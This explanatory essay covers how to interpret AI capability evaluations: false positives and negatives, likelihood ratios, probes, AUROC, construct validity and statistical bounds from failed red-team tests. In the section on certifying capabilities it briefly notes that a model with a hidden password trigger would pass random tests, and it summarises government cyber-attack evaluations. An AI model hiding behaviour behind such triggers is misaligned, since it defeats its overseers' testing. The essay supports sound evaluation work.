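# Testing whether an AI system has a capability: what failed tests, passed tests and probes can show

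## Why a test result is not yet a capability

A capability evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do. Evaluators usually either give the system tasks and score its answers, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from the system's internal activity. From the result they infer a capability, which is something the system would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if it directed its processing at the task. This inference can be wrong because a result usually has more than one possible cause.

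### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher. He answered questions by tapping his foot, and by 1904 he appeared to add, multiply, read, spell, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. Thousands of people watched him, including professional horse trainers, and nobody spotted a signal. He even answered strangers when von Osten was away, so plain fraud seemed unlikely. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks. The commission took no position on whether Hans could think, but many people read its report as confirmation that he could.

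In the autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran controlled experiments in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. His main method, described in *Clever Hans* (1911), was to ask the horse questions whose answers nobody present knew. Pfungst held up numeral cards that only Hans could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner had seen the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the same sums knowing the answers, he got 29 right. Pfungst kept switching between the two conditions, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the gap.

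Hans was evidently getting his answers from the questioner, and tests with blinders showed that he got them by sight. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had given much less clear results. In 39 of those 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans got 72% of the doubtful ones right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind ones, which made Hans right in slightly more than half of his "blind" trials and made it seem that he did not need to see anyone.

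The cue was a movement of the head. People bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

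Hans did have a remarkable ability to react to movements that an experienced circus manager had missed, but his audiences mistook it for arithmetic. Their test lacked construct validity, meaning that the score did not support their interpretation of it. His failures could also mislead. Hans refused to respond to most people who tested him, and Pfungst had to befriend him before he would answer reliably, so a visitor who got no taps learned very little about what the horse could do. The corresponding work with AI models is called elicitation, and it means finding the prompts, tools, computing budget or training that bring out a system's best performance.

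### The two errors

Students of animal behaviour took the case to heart. As *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts, they went on to design special apparatus that kept contact between animal and experimenter to a minimum, in order to avoid false positives. That term belongs to a small table that doctors use for diagnostic tests, and it fits capabilities equally well:

| Result | Capability present | Capability absent |
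|---|---|---|
| Pass | True positive | False positive |
| Fail | False negative | True negative |

A false positive is a pass without the capability, as when the horse Hans answered sums correctly but couldn't do arithmetic. A false negative is a failure despite having the capability. Hans's failure to respond to a visitor would have been a false negative if the visitor had been testing whether he could detect head movements, which he could.

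Two rates describe how often a test avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the probability that the test is positive when the capability is present. Specificity is the probability that it is negative when the capability is absent. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 1*, illustrate them with liver scans. Of 258 patients with an abnormal liver, 231 had a positive scan, a sensitivity of 0.90. Of 86 patients with a normal liver, 54 had a negative scan, a specificity of 0.63. Doctors knew which livers were abnormal from biopsies, operations and post-mortems. Capabilities have no equivalent procedure, so evaluators have to estimate these rates on systems whose abilities they know from other evidence.

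The likelihood ratio puts the two rates together. It measures how much more probable a result is if the capability is present than if it is absent, and each result has its own:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

For the liver scan, LR+ is about 2.4 and LR− is about 0.17. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Hans shows how a test can look impressive and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose that a horse that could add would get 29 of 31 sums right, whoever asked. Hans could not add, but he also got 29 of 31 right when the questioner knew the answer. A correct answer was therefore as probable from a horse that could not add as from one that could, so no number of correct answers would have been evidence that Hans could add. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans got only 3 right, so the ratio for a correct answer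 rises to 29/3, or about 9.7, and the ratio for a wrong answer falls to 2/28, or about 0.07. Pfungst's precaution raised the test's specificity from 6% to 90% and, on this assumption, left its sensitivity unchanged.

What the ratio does to an opinion depends on where the opinion started. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is that the posterior odds (the odds after seeing the result) equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, work through a case in which the "test" for obstructive airway disease is a history of very heavy smoking, 40 pack-years or more, where one pack-year is a pack a day for a year. Among 148 patients with the disease, 42 had smoked that much. Among 144 without it, only 2 had. The ratio is 20.4. Take a patient whose chance of having the disease looked like 10% beforehand:

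- prior odds: 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11
- posterior odds: 0.11 × 20.4 = 2.27
- posterior probability: 2.27 / (1 + 2.27) = 0.69

A negative result changes the estimate only slightly, because most people with the disease had not smoked that heavily either (the sensitivity is 28%). The likelihood ratio for a negative result is 0.73, which lowers the patient's chance of having the disease from 10% to about 7.5%. The same test can therefore give strong evidence with one result and weak evidence with the other. Deeks and Altman cite a rule of thumb that ratios above 10 or below 0.1 count as strong evidence in most circumstances.

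A test's sensitivity is the probability that someone who is ill will test positive. To find the probability that someone who tests positive is ill, we also need the test's specificity and the prior odds of illness, so a sensitivity of 90% doesn't by itself mean a 90% chance of illness. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies the likelihood ratios used for medical tests to statistical significance tests, with power in place of sensitivity.

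### Activations and linear probes

Pfungst could only watch the horse from outside. Researchers with access to a language model's internals can also record what happens inside it as it runs.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. Another part, the feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Activations are all the numbers the model computes between input and output, including the residual stream. They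 change with each new text, while the model's weights, which are fixed by training, stay the same.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations differ between sentences in the past tense and sentences in the present. She collects a few hundred of each and labels them. She runs them through the model and saves one vector per sentence from a chosen layer, typically the vector of the last token or the average over all tokens. The model itself does not change at any point. Then she fits a linear classifier to the saved vectors, with one weight for each number in the vector plus a constant:

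score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. If the vector held just three numbers, 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe had weights 2, −1 and 0 and a constant of −0.5, the score would be 0.4 + 1.0 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.9. A score above zero counts as "past". The researcher trains the probe by adjusting the weights and the constant until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, then tests it on sentences she kept out of the training. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, takes a weighted sum at every token and averages the sums over the text.

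Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and insisted that taking a reading must not influence the model. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a probe, unlike a thermometer, learns from examples. A classifier with enough weights and too few examples can fit even random labels, and Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's readings would then mean nothing. This is why the probe is tested on held-out sentences.

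### AUROC

A probe produces a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more of the true cases (higher sensitivity) but also raises more false alarms (lower specificity). Radar engineers in the 1950s dealt with this by plotting sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible cut-off, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (Altman and Bland, 1994, *Diagnostic tests 3*). A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that negative cases tend to score higher than positive ones.

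Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982) shows how to calculate this area by counting. A reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each normal scan with each abnormal one gives 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, and another 310 were ties, which count half. The area is therefore (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893.

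An AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including some that nobody may ever use, and the likelihood ratio can differ a lot from one cut-off to another. If only "definitely abnormal" counts as positive, the reader catches 33 of the 51 abnormal scans with 2 false alarms, and LR+ is about 19. If "probably abnormal" also counts, the reader catches 44 with 13 false alarms, and LR+ drops below 4. The AUROC is 0.893 in both cases. Anyone acting on a single probe reading needs the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off in use.

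### Two fallible instruments

Task tests and probes can both err in either direction. A model may pass a task because the wording of the questions gives the answers away, or fail it because the instructions were confusing or the scoring program rejected the format of the answer. A probe for past tense may score well because all the past-tense sentences in its training data happened to be longer than the others. It may also score badly even though the information is there, because a weighted sum cannot pick it out in that form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this last point with a photograph of a lion. The file printed as raw computer code holds at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion by looking at the code.

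A good probe score shows that someone can predict the label from the model's activations. This property, called decodability, is not a capability, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the information for anything. The score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on what a much simpler model, or a randomised one, would have scored.

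The question to ask about a claimed capability depends on the evidence. If the model failed a test, would that test have detected the capability had it been there? If the model passed, did it use the ability the test was meant to measure, or a cue that gave away the answer? If the evidence comes from a probe, does the probe detect the concept it is labeled with, or some other feature that occurred alongside that concept in the training data?

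## Stating the claim before testing it

The claim "the model can do arithmetic" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which problems count, how many the model may get wrong, whether it may use a calculator, or what counts as "the model". Two people can disagree about what a failed test shows just because they interpret the claim differently. An evaluator therefore has to begin by stating the claim precisely enough that a result could count against it.

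### What the claim has to specify

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him, someone has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an operationalisation construct. The tester also has to set the background conditions, such as the lighting, how long Kevin may look, and whether he may touch the glaze. If all the vases come from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence about Ming vases only as far as Yuan and Ming vases are alike.

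For a language model, the test items might be pairs of two-digit numbers, and success might mean outputting their sum. A prompting strategy has to turn each pair into text the model can process, such as "What is 23 + 34?", and a different strategy can produce a different result from the same pair. The prompting strategy is a background condition, as are the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities.

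Harding and Sharadin take the model to be the function its weights compute, and they treat everything wrapped around it as background. They admit this is largely a convention. The choice matters because commercial models come with hidden instructions, search tools and content filters. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would still have the harmful capability, but the model and filter together would not. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a capability missing from the bare model can appear once software around it manages its steps. In their example, the cooperative card game Hanabi, added reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play.

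The claim also needs to specify how reliably the system must succeed. A program that picks words at random will occasionally answer any question correctly, so one success proves little. The reliability required depends on the capability. An evaluator testing for hate speech, for example, may worry about a model that produces it in even one situation.

A testable version of the arithmetic claim might look like this:

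| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The weights of model M, without a calculator or other tools |
| Task | Adding two positive two-digit whole numbers |
| Success | The output contains the correct sum and no other answer |
| Conditions | One question at a time, in English, with no worked examples |
| Reliability | Correct on at least 95% of randomly chosen pairs |

A score of 60% on several hundred sums would be strong evidence against this claim, but it would not show that M cannot add. "M can add" is true if M adds reliably under some suitable conditions, so "M cannot add" means that M does not add reliably under any suitable conditions, which takes much more evidence to support.

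### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin argue that a model can reliably succeed at a task under some conditions without having the capability, because its success can be a coincidence. They think most machine learning researchers assume that reliable success under some conditions is enough. Suppose someone instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers.

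Their alternative borrows from a long philosophical tradition about human abilities, in which a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to do X. The word does not imply that the model wants or intends anything. A model tries to do X, in their sense, when being directed at X is the best explanation of its output. A good explanation predicts what would happen if things were different, so they propose two checks:

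- If the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, the output should change.
- If the evaluator changes something that does not matter, the output should stay the same.

A model that is adding 23 + 34 should switch from 57 to 58 when 23 becomes 24, and should still give 57 when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The first check needs a new question with a different answer, so 24 + 33 would not work because it also equals 57. The model instructed to say 57 fails the first check, and a model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second. A model can also attempt addition but do it incorrectly. One that always forgot to carry the ten would pass both checks but get many other sums wrong.

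To evaluate a model this way, Harding and Sharadin would run many test items under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the checks, and see how often the model succeeds on the rest. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 200 sums and gets 135 of the other 150 right. Its raw score is 67.5%, but its success rate when it tries is 90%. The same distinction helps describe safety training, which in their view usually makes a model much less likely to try to produce hate speech but not much less able to produce it.

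But discarding outputs can inflate a model's score. For example, a model might have memorised half of all two-digit sums and guess the others. Its guesses change when the question is reworded, so the second check discards them as non-attempts, leaving a perfect score for a model that cannot add. Harding and Sharadin advise more caution when a model attempts fewer items, which helps but sets no threshold. It seems safest to report both rates and the number of outputs discarded.

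### A model that never tries

The account is hardest to apply to a case Harding and Sharadin raise themselves, in which a model's safety training has worked perfectly and no prompt gets it to try to produce hate speech. Intuitively, the training has removed the ability. Yet perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, in which case their analysis implies that it still has the ability. Their test cannot settle this because there are no attempts to score.

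They are not sure that "if it tried, it would succeed" is definitely true or false here, because they mean so little by trying. They also mention a possible repair from work on human abilities, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to the result. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would amount to the action. The perfectly trained model would then lack the ability, since those outputs have almost no probability.

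This gives the intuitive answer but creates two problems. Someone has to decide how improbable an action must be before it no longer counts as available. The model's ability also now depends partly on how inclined it is to act, although the conditional analysis was meant to separate the two. An evaluator may do better to make two claims, one about how often the model tries under ordinary use and one about what it can do after a little retraining. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, but they accept that success after very little retraining is indirect evidence about the old one.

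The second check is also hard to run on some ordinary tasks. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input may matter, so the evaluator may have no harmless change to use. Harding and Sharadin accept that in such cases researchers may have to look inside the model.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished between what a system can do and what it does on a given occasion. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky called the first competence and the second performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define the terms so that they apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

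Performance does not always reflect competence. A student who cheats can do well on a test without being competent, and a competent student who panics can do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily consider the first possibility with language models but almost never the second. They see this as a bias, probably an overreaction to the habit of treating chatbots as people.

One form of the bias is to assume that every failure shows a lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the mistake with an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. In one method, a model was given two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and had to reply with the number of the better one. The other method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences, and it often made the models look better. The first method is more demanding because the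 model has to make an explicit judgement about grammar as well as keep track of it. Too little computation or interference within the network can also hide a competence. For example, researchers who trained small networks on a form of addition found that a network could have learned a general method but still perform badly because memorised answers interfered.

Comparisons with people make the problem worse. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should allow for such differences in constraints. Harding and Sharadin extend the argument to comparisons between models, where giving every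 model the same prompt can be unfair if it suits one of them better.

The other form of the bias is to dismiss a model's success because it used a different method from a human's. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general method for addition can add, even if no person adds that way. A model that had only memorised a large table of sums would not count as able to add, because it would fail on sums outside the table.

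The weak point of this approach is deciding which demands are extra. Language models do well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that they do worse when the alphabet is scrambled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a demand is extra if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. This criterion is reasonable but hard to apply from outside the system, and without a rule fixed in advance, almost any failure can be excused afterwards. If the claim had specified whether analogical reasoning includes keeping count, both sides would have known what the scrambled alphabet could show.

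### A false-belief question in the wrong format

In a standard false-belief test, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. Where will he look for it? The right answer is the blue cupboard, and giving it is supposed to require tracking what Maxi believes.

Now put the question to a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no training in following instructions. Told to reply with only the letter A or B, it may carry on with another question, and so fail. But van Duijn and colleagues note that such a model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions. The evaluator can end the story with "Maxi looks for his chocolate in the" and compare the probabilities of the two cupboards. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*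 (2026) uses this score:

log-odds = log₂(p(start) / p(end))

Here "start" is the original location and "end" is the new one. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.12 and "green" 0.03, the score is log₂(4) = 2. A positive score is correct if Maxi did not see the move, and a score of zero or below is correct if he did. The test needs both kinds of story, because a model that always preferred the original location would get every false-belief story right without tracking anyone's beliefs.

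Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to answers, instead of by the answers it writes, does not always raise its score much. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) reports that GPT-3 was correct about 74.5% of the time when scored by probabilities and 73.4% when scored by its written answers, compared with 82.7% for people. Models scored by probabilities can also still fall short of the human level. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) finds that the probabilities of 41 models with downloadable weights respond to what a character knows, but less strongly than people's answers do.

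The base model's failure is good evidence against the claim that it can answer questions about beliefs in the required format, which a company choosing a chatbot would care about. A researcher studying what models learn from text would care more about whether the model's predictions take account of what characters believe, and the failure is hardly evidence about that. Even a perfect score based on the model's probabilities would leave open whether it tracks beliefs or relies on patterns of wording that happen to go with them.

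### What would justify reading a score as a capability

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what gives a test construct validity. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares their main answers and applies them to benchmarks, the standard sets of test items researchers use to score models.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) held that a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations to other abilities and to observable results. Someone designing a reasoning benchmark would have to draw up this network first. They might include tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and predict that reasoning scores rise with working memory but are unrelated to emotional intelligence. They would then check those predictions across many models. If a model scored very high on reasoning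 and very low on working memory, either the benchmark or the theory would need revising. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, but admits that the best available networks describe human minds and may not fit language models.

Differences in model size make such predictions harder to check. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that size predicts so much of a model's performance that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores often measure little more than size. Bigger models tend to score better on both reasoning and memory, so a correlation between the two is weaker evidence than it would be in people. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities, plus some measurement error, produce the scores. Its capability estimates predicted results on unseen benchmarks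 better than a method based on scaling laws alone.

Messick and Kane treat validity as a property of how someone uses a score. The same benchmark can support one conclusion and not another, so anyone who relies on a score needs an argument for each step from the score to the conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) works through such an argument for ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. To conclude from ImageNet scores that image classification has progressed, a researcher has to argue that the scores would hold up on new images of the same kind, then on other image benchmarks, and then for the task in general. Basing a decision on the scores would also require evidence about usefulness, fairness and side effects.

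Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a much better guide to which model is ahead than to how many errors a model will make elsewhere. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. About 20% of the images also have more than one plausible label. A reasoning benchmark would need the same scrutiny. A law firm that wanted to use a score of 80% to justify letting a model check contracts would need evidence that the benchmark's tasks resemble checking contracts and that the remaining errors are tolerable.

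Borsboom's account is stricter than either, because it requires that the ability exist in the system and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. For a language model, that would mean finding the mechanism, which Freiesleben considers too much to ask for something as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach because nobody has yet settled what "reasoning" means for a language model. That seems right for research on the concept itself. Kane's approach is more useful for someone who has to act on a score, because it requires them to state how they will use the score.

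### How often papers say what they tested

Published evaluations often leave out basic details. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large research index and found 18,574 papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. A language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a readable PDF. The researchers coded a sample by hand as a check.

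The researchers measured how far behind the tested models were using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. In 2025, 810 of 8,775 papers tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, or used an unspecified "ChatGPT" that the researchers counted as GPT-3.5.

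The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give the date of testing. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. So the typical paper did lag behind the frontier, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

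The figures on missing settings come from the full texts and do not depend on guessed dates:

| Detail | Share of relevant papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether a reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All the settings that apply | 1.18% (36 of 3,052) |

The papers with readable full texts are not a random sample, since medicine and education are over-represented, but the sample would have to be very unusual for the true figure to be far above 1%. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested.

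Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so they cannot say how many conclusions a newer model or better settings would overturn. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no evidence of this. At a minimum, they propose that authors state the exact model version, the capability their claim is about and, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. This would take about two sentences in most papers.

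## Calculating what a failed test shows

When a model fails a test of a precisely stated claim about a capability, the chance that it has the capability falls. The size of the drop depends mainly on the test's sensitivity, meaning how often the test would detect the capability if the model had it.

On hard tasks, sensitivity can be low even for very capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). At that success rate, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing.

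### From one failure to nine

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.3, so a model with the capability fails it with probability 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Suppose also that a model without the capability always fails, and that the evaluator starts with even odds, so the prior odds are 1.

- likelihood ratio of a failure: 0.7 / 1 = 0.7
- posterior odds: 1 × 0.7 = 0.7
- posterior probability: 0.7 / (1 + 0.7) = 0.41

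The failure lowers the probability that the model has the capability only from 50% to 41%. If the sensitivity were 0.95, the likelihood ratio would be 0.05 and the probability would fall to 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%.

The result also depends on how confident the evaluator was before the test. An evaluator who was 90% sure that the model had the capability, perhaps because its predecessor nearly passed, starts with odds of 9. One failure on the better test lowers the odds to 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, which still leaves a 31% chance that the model has the capability.

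Repeating a weak test makes it more informative, provided the failures are independent, meaning that a model with the capability is no more likely to fail an attempt because it failed the previous one. The likelihood ratios then multiply. Nine failures at a sensitivity of 0.3 give a combined ratio of 0.7⁹ = 0.040, and the probability that the model has the capability falls to 0.040 / 1.040, or about 4%. Nine failures on the weak test are slightly stronger evidence than one failure on the strong test.

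| Sensitivity of one attempt | After 1 failure | After 3 failures | After 9 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The top row is realistic for some current tests. A joint evaluation by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 0.1, the institutes had a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of seeing no successes in ten attempts.

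### When every test fails for the same reason

The nine failures may have a common cause. The scoring program might reject the format of the model's answers, or every task might require a tool that the model does not have. Either problem would make the tenth attempt fail too, even if the model has the capability being tested.

AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, is meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview could not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. More attempts that got stuck in the same place would not have helped answer that question. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI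 tests*). That does not show that the first version could have done it, since the two versions may differ in ability.

To account for a blind spot shared by all the tests, suppose there is a 20% chance that none of them can detect the capability when it is present, and that each attempt otherwise has a sensitivity of 0.3.

- probability of nine failures if the capability is present: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7⁹ = 0.232
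- probability of nine failures if it is absent: 1
- posterior probability: 0.232 / 1.232 = 0.19

Nine failures now leave a 19% chance that the model has the capability, instead of 4%. (If the average sensitivity of 0.3 already includes the blind cases, the figure is about 17%.) Further failures shrink the 0.8 × 0.7ⁿ term but not the 0.2, so the probability can never fall below 0.2 / 1.2, or one in six. To get below that, the evaluator needs either evidence that the battery is not blind or a second battery that would be blind for different reasons. If the second battery also has a 20% chance of being blind, independent of the first, both are blind only 4% of the time and the lowest possible probability drops to about 4%.

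A long run of agreeing results can become weaker evidence as it grows. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine testing a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element itself, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first five positive results make a British origin more likely. Each positive after that makes it less likely, because the longer the unbroken run, the more likely it is that the pot came from a workshop that added the element. The probability of a British origin eventually returns to its starting value of 50%.

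The same thing can happen with failed capability tests if a model without the capability occasionally passes by luck. Suppose such a model passes 5% of the time, but no model ever passes a test in a broken battery. With the other numbers unchanged, ten failures lower the probability that the model has the capability to 25%. After thirty failures it is back up to 35%, because even a model without the capability should have passed at least once by then, so the lack of any pass suggests that the battery is broken.

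Some researchers think blind spots make failed tests nearly worthless as evidence of absence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out the model's best performance. More training or better supporting software might turn failure into success. This amounts to claiming that nobody knows the sensitivity used in the calculation. The objection is a good one if the evaluator has only guessed at 0.95, but much weaker if the evaluator has measured the sensitivity on similar models known to have the capability.

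### What a clean record says about a rate

The examples so far treat a capability as either present or absent. Often the question is how frequently a model succeeds. If its success rate is p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95% standard:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

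For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful output from a model.

| Trials, all failures | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
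|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 41 | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If a system fails all of 100 trials, success rates above about 3% can be excluded with 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a success. The 95% means that if the true rate were as high as the bound, the system would fail every trial only 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability would depend on the prior.

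The row for 41 trials matches a real result. Kimi K3 also attempted 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. If the tasks count as independent draws, Kimi K3's success rate on tasks of this kind could still be as high as 7%. The result is good evidence that Kimi K3 is much less capable than those models at this, but not as good evidence that it can't do it at all.

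Even a bound of 1 in 1,000 may be too loose for a model that answers billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast rarer behaviour without running billions of tests. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which is informative even when the behaviour never appears. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They used this trend to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. The forecast relies on the trend continuing beyond the tested range.

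All of these bounds concern an average over the kind of task sampled. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that testing a model from outside cannot in general certify a claim about every task in a large family, because the exceptions may all be among the untested tasks. If a model behaves differently on M tasks out of N, and nothing reveals which ones, an evaluator needs on the order of N/M queries to find one. For example, a model that gave dangerous instructions only after a secret password would appear safe on almost any random test.

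### What counts as a trial

If a model fails the same puzzle a hundred times, the evaluator has learned a lot about that puzzle and very little about others, so the runs are not a hundred trials of puzzle-solving in general.

Ten puzzles run ten times each fall somewhere in between. If the runs of a puzzle always agree, there are really ten trials and the upper bound is 26%. If they are no more alike than runs of different puzzles, there are a hundred trials and the bound is 3%. Kaur uses a standard correction for cases in the middle:

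effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of trials from 100 to about 53 and raises the bound to roughly 5.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 18 and the bound is about 15%. Kaur warns that using the effective number in the formula for the bound is only an approximation. When every trial fails, the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from the results and has to take it from tests of other models or assume a cautiously high value.

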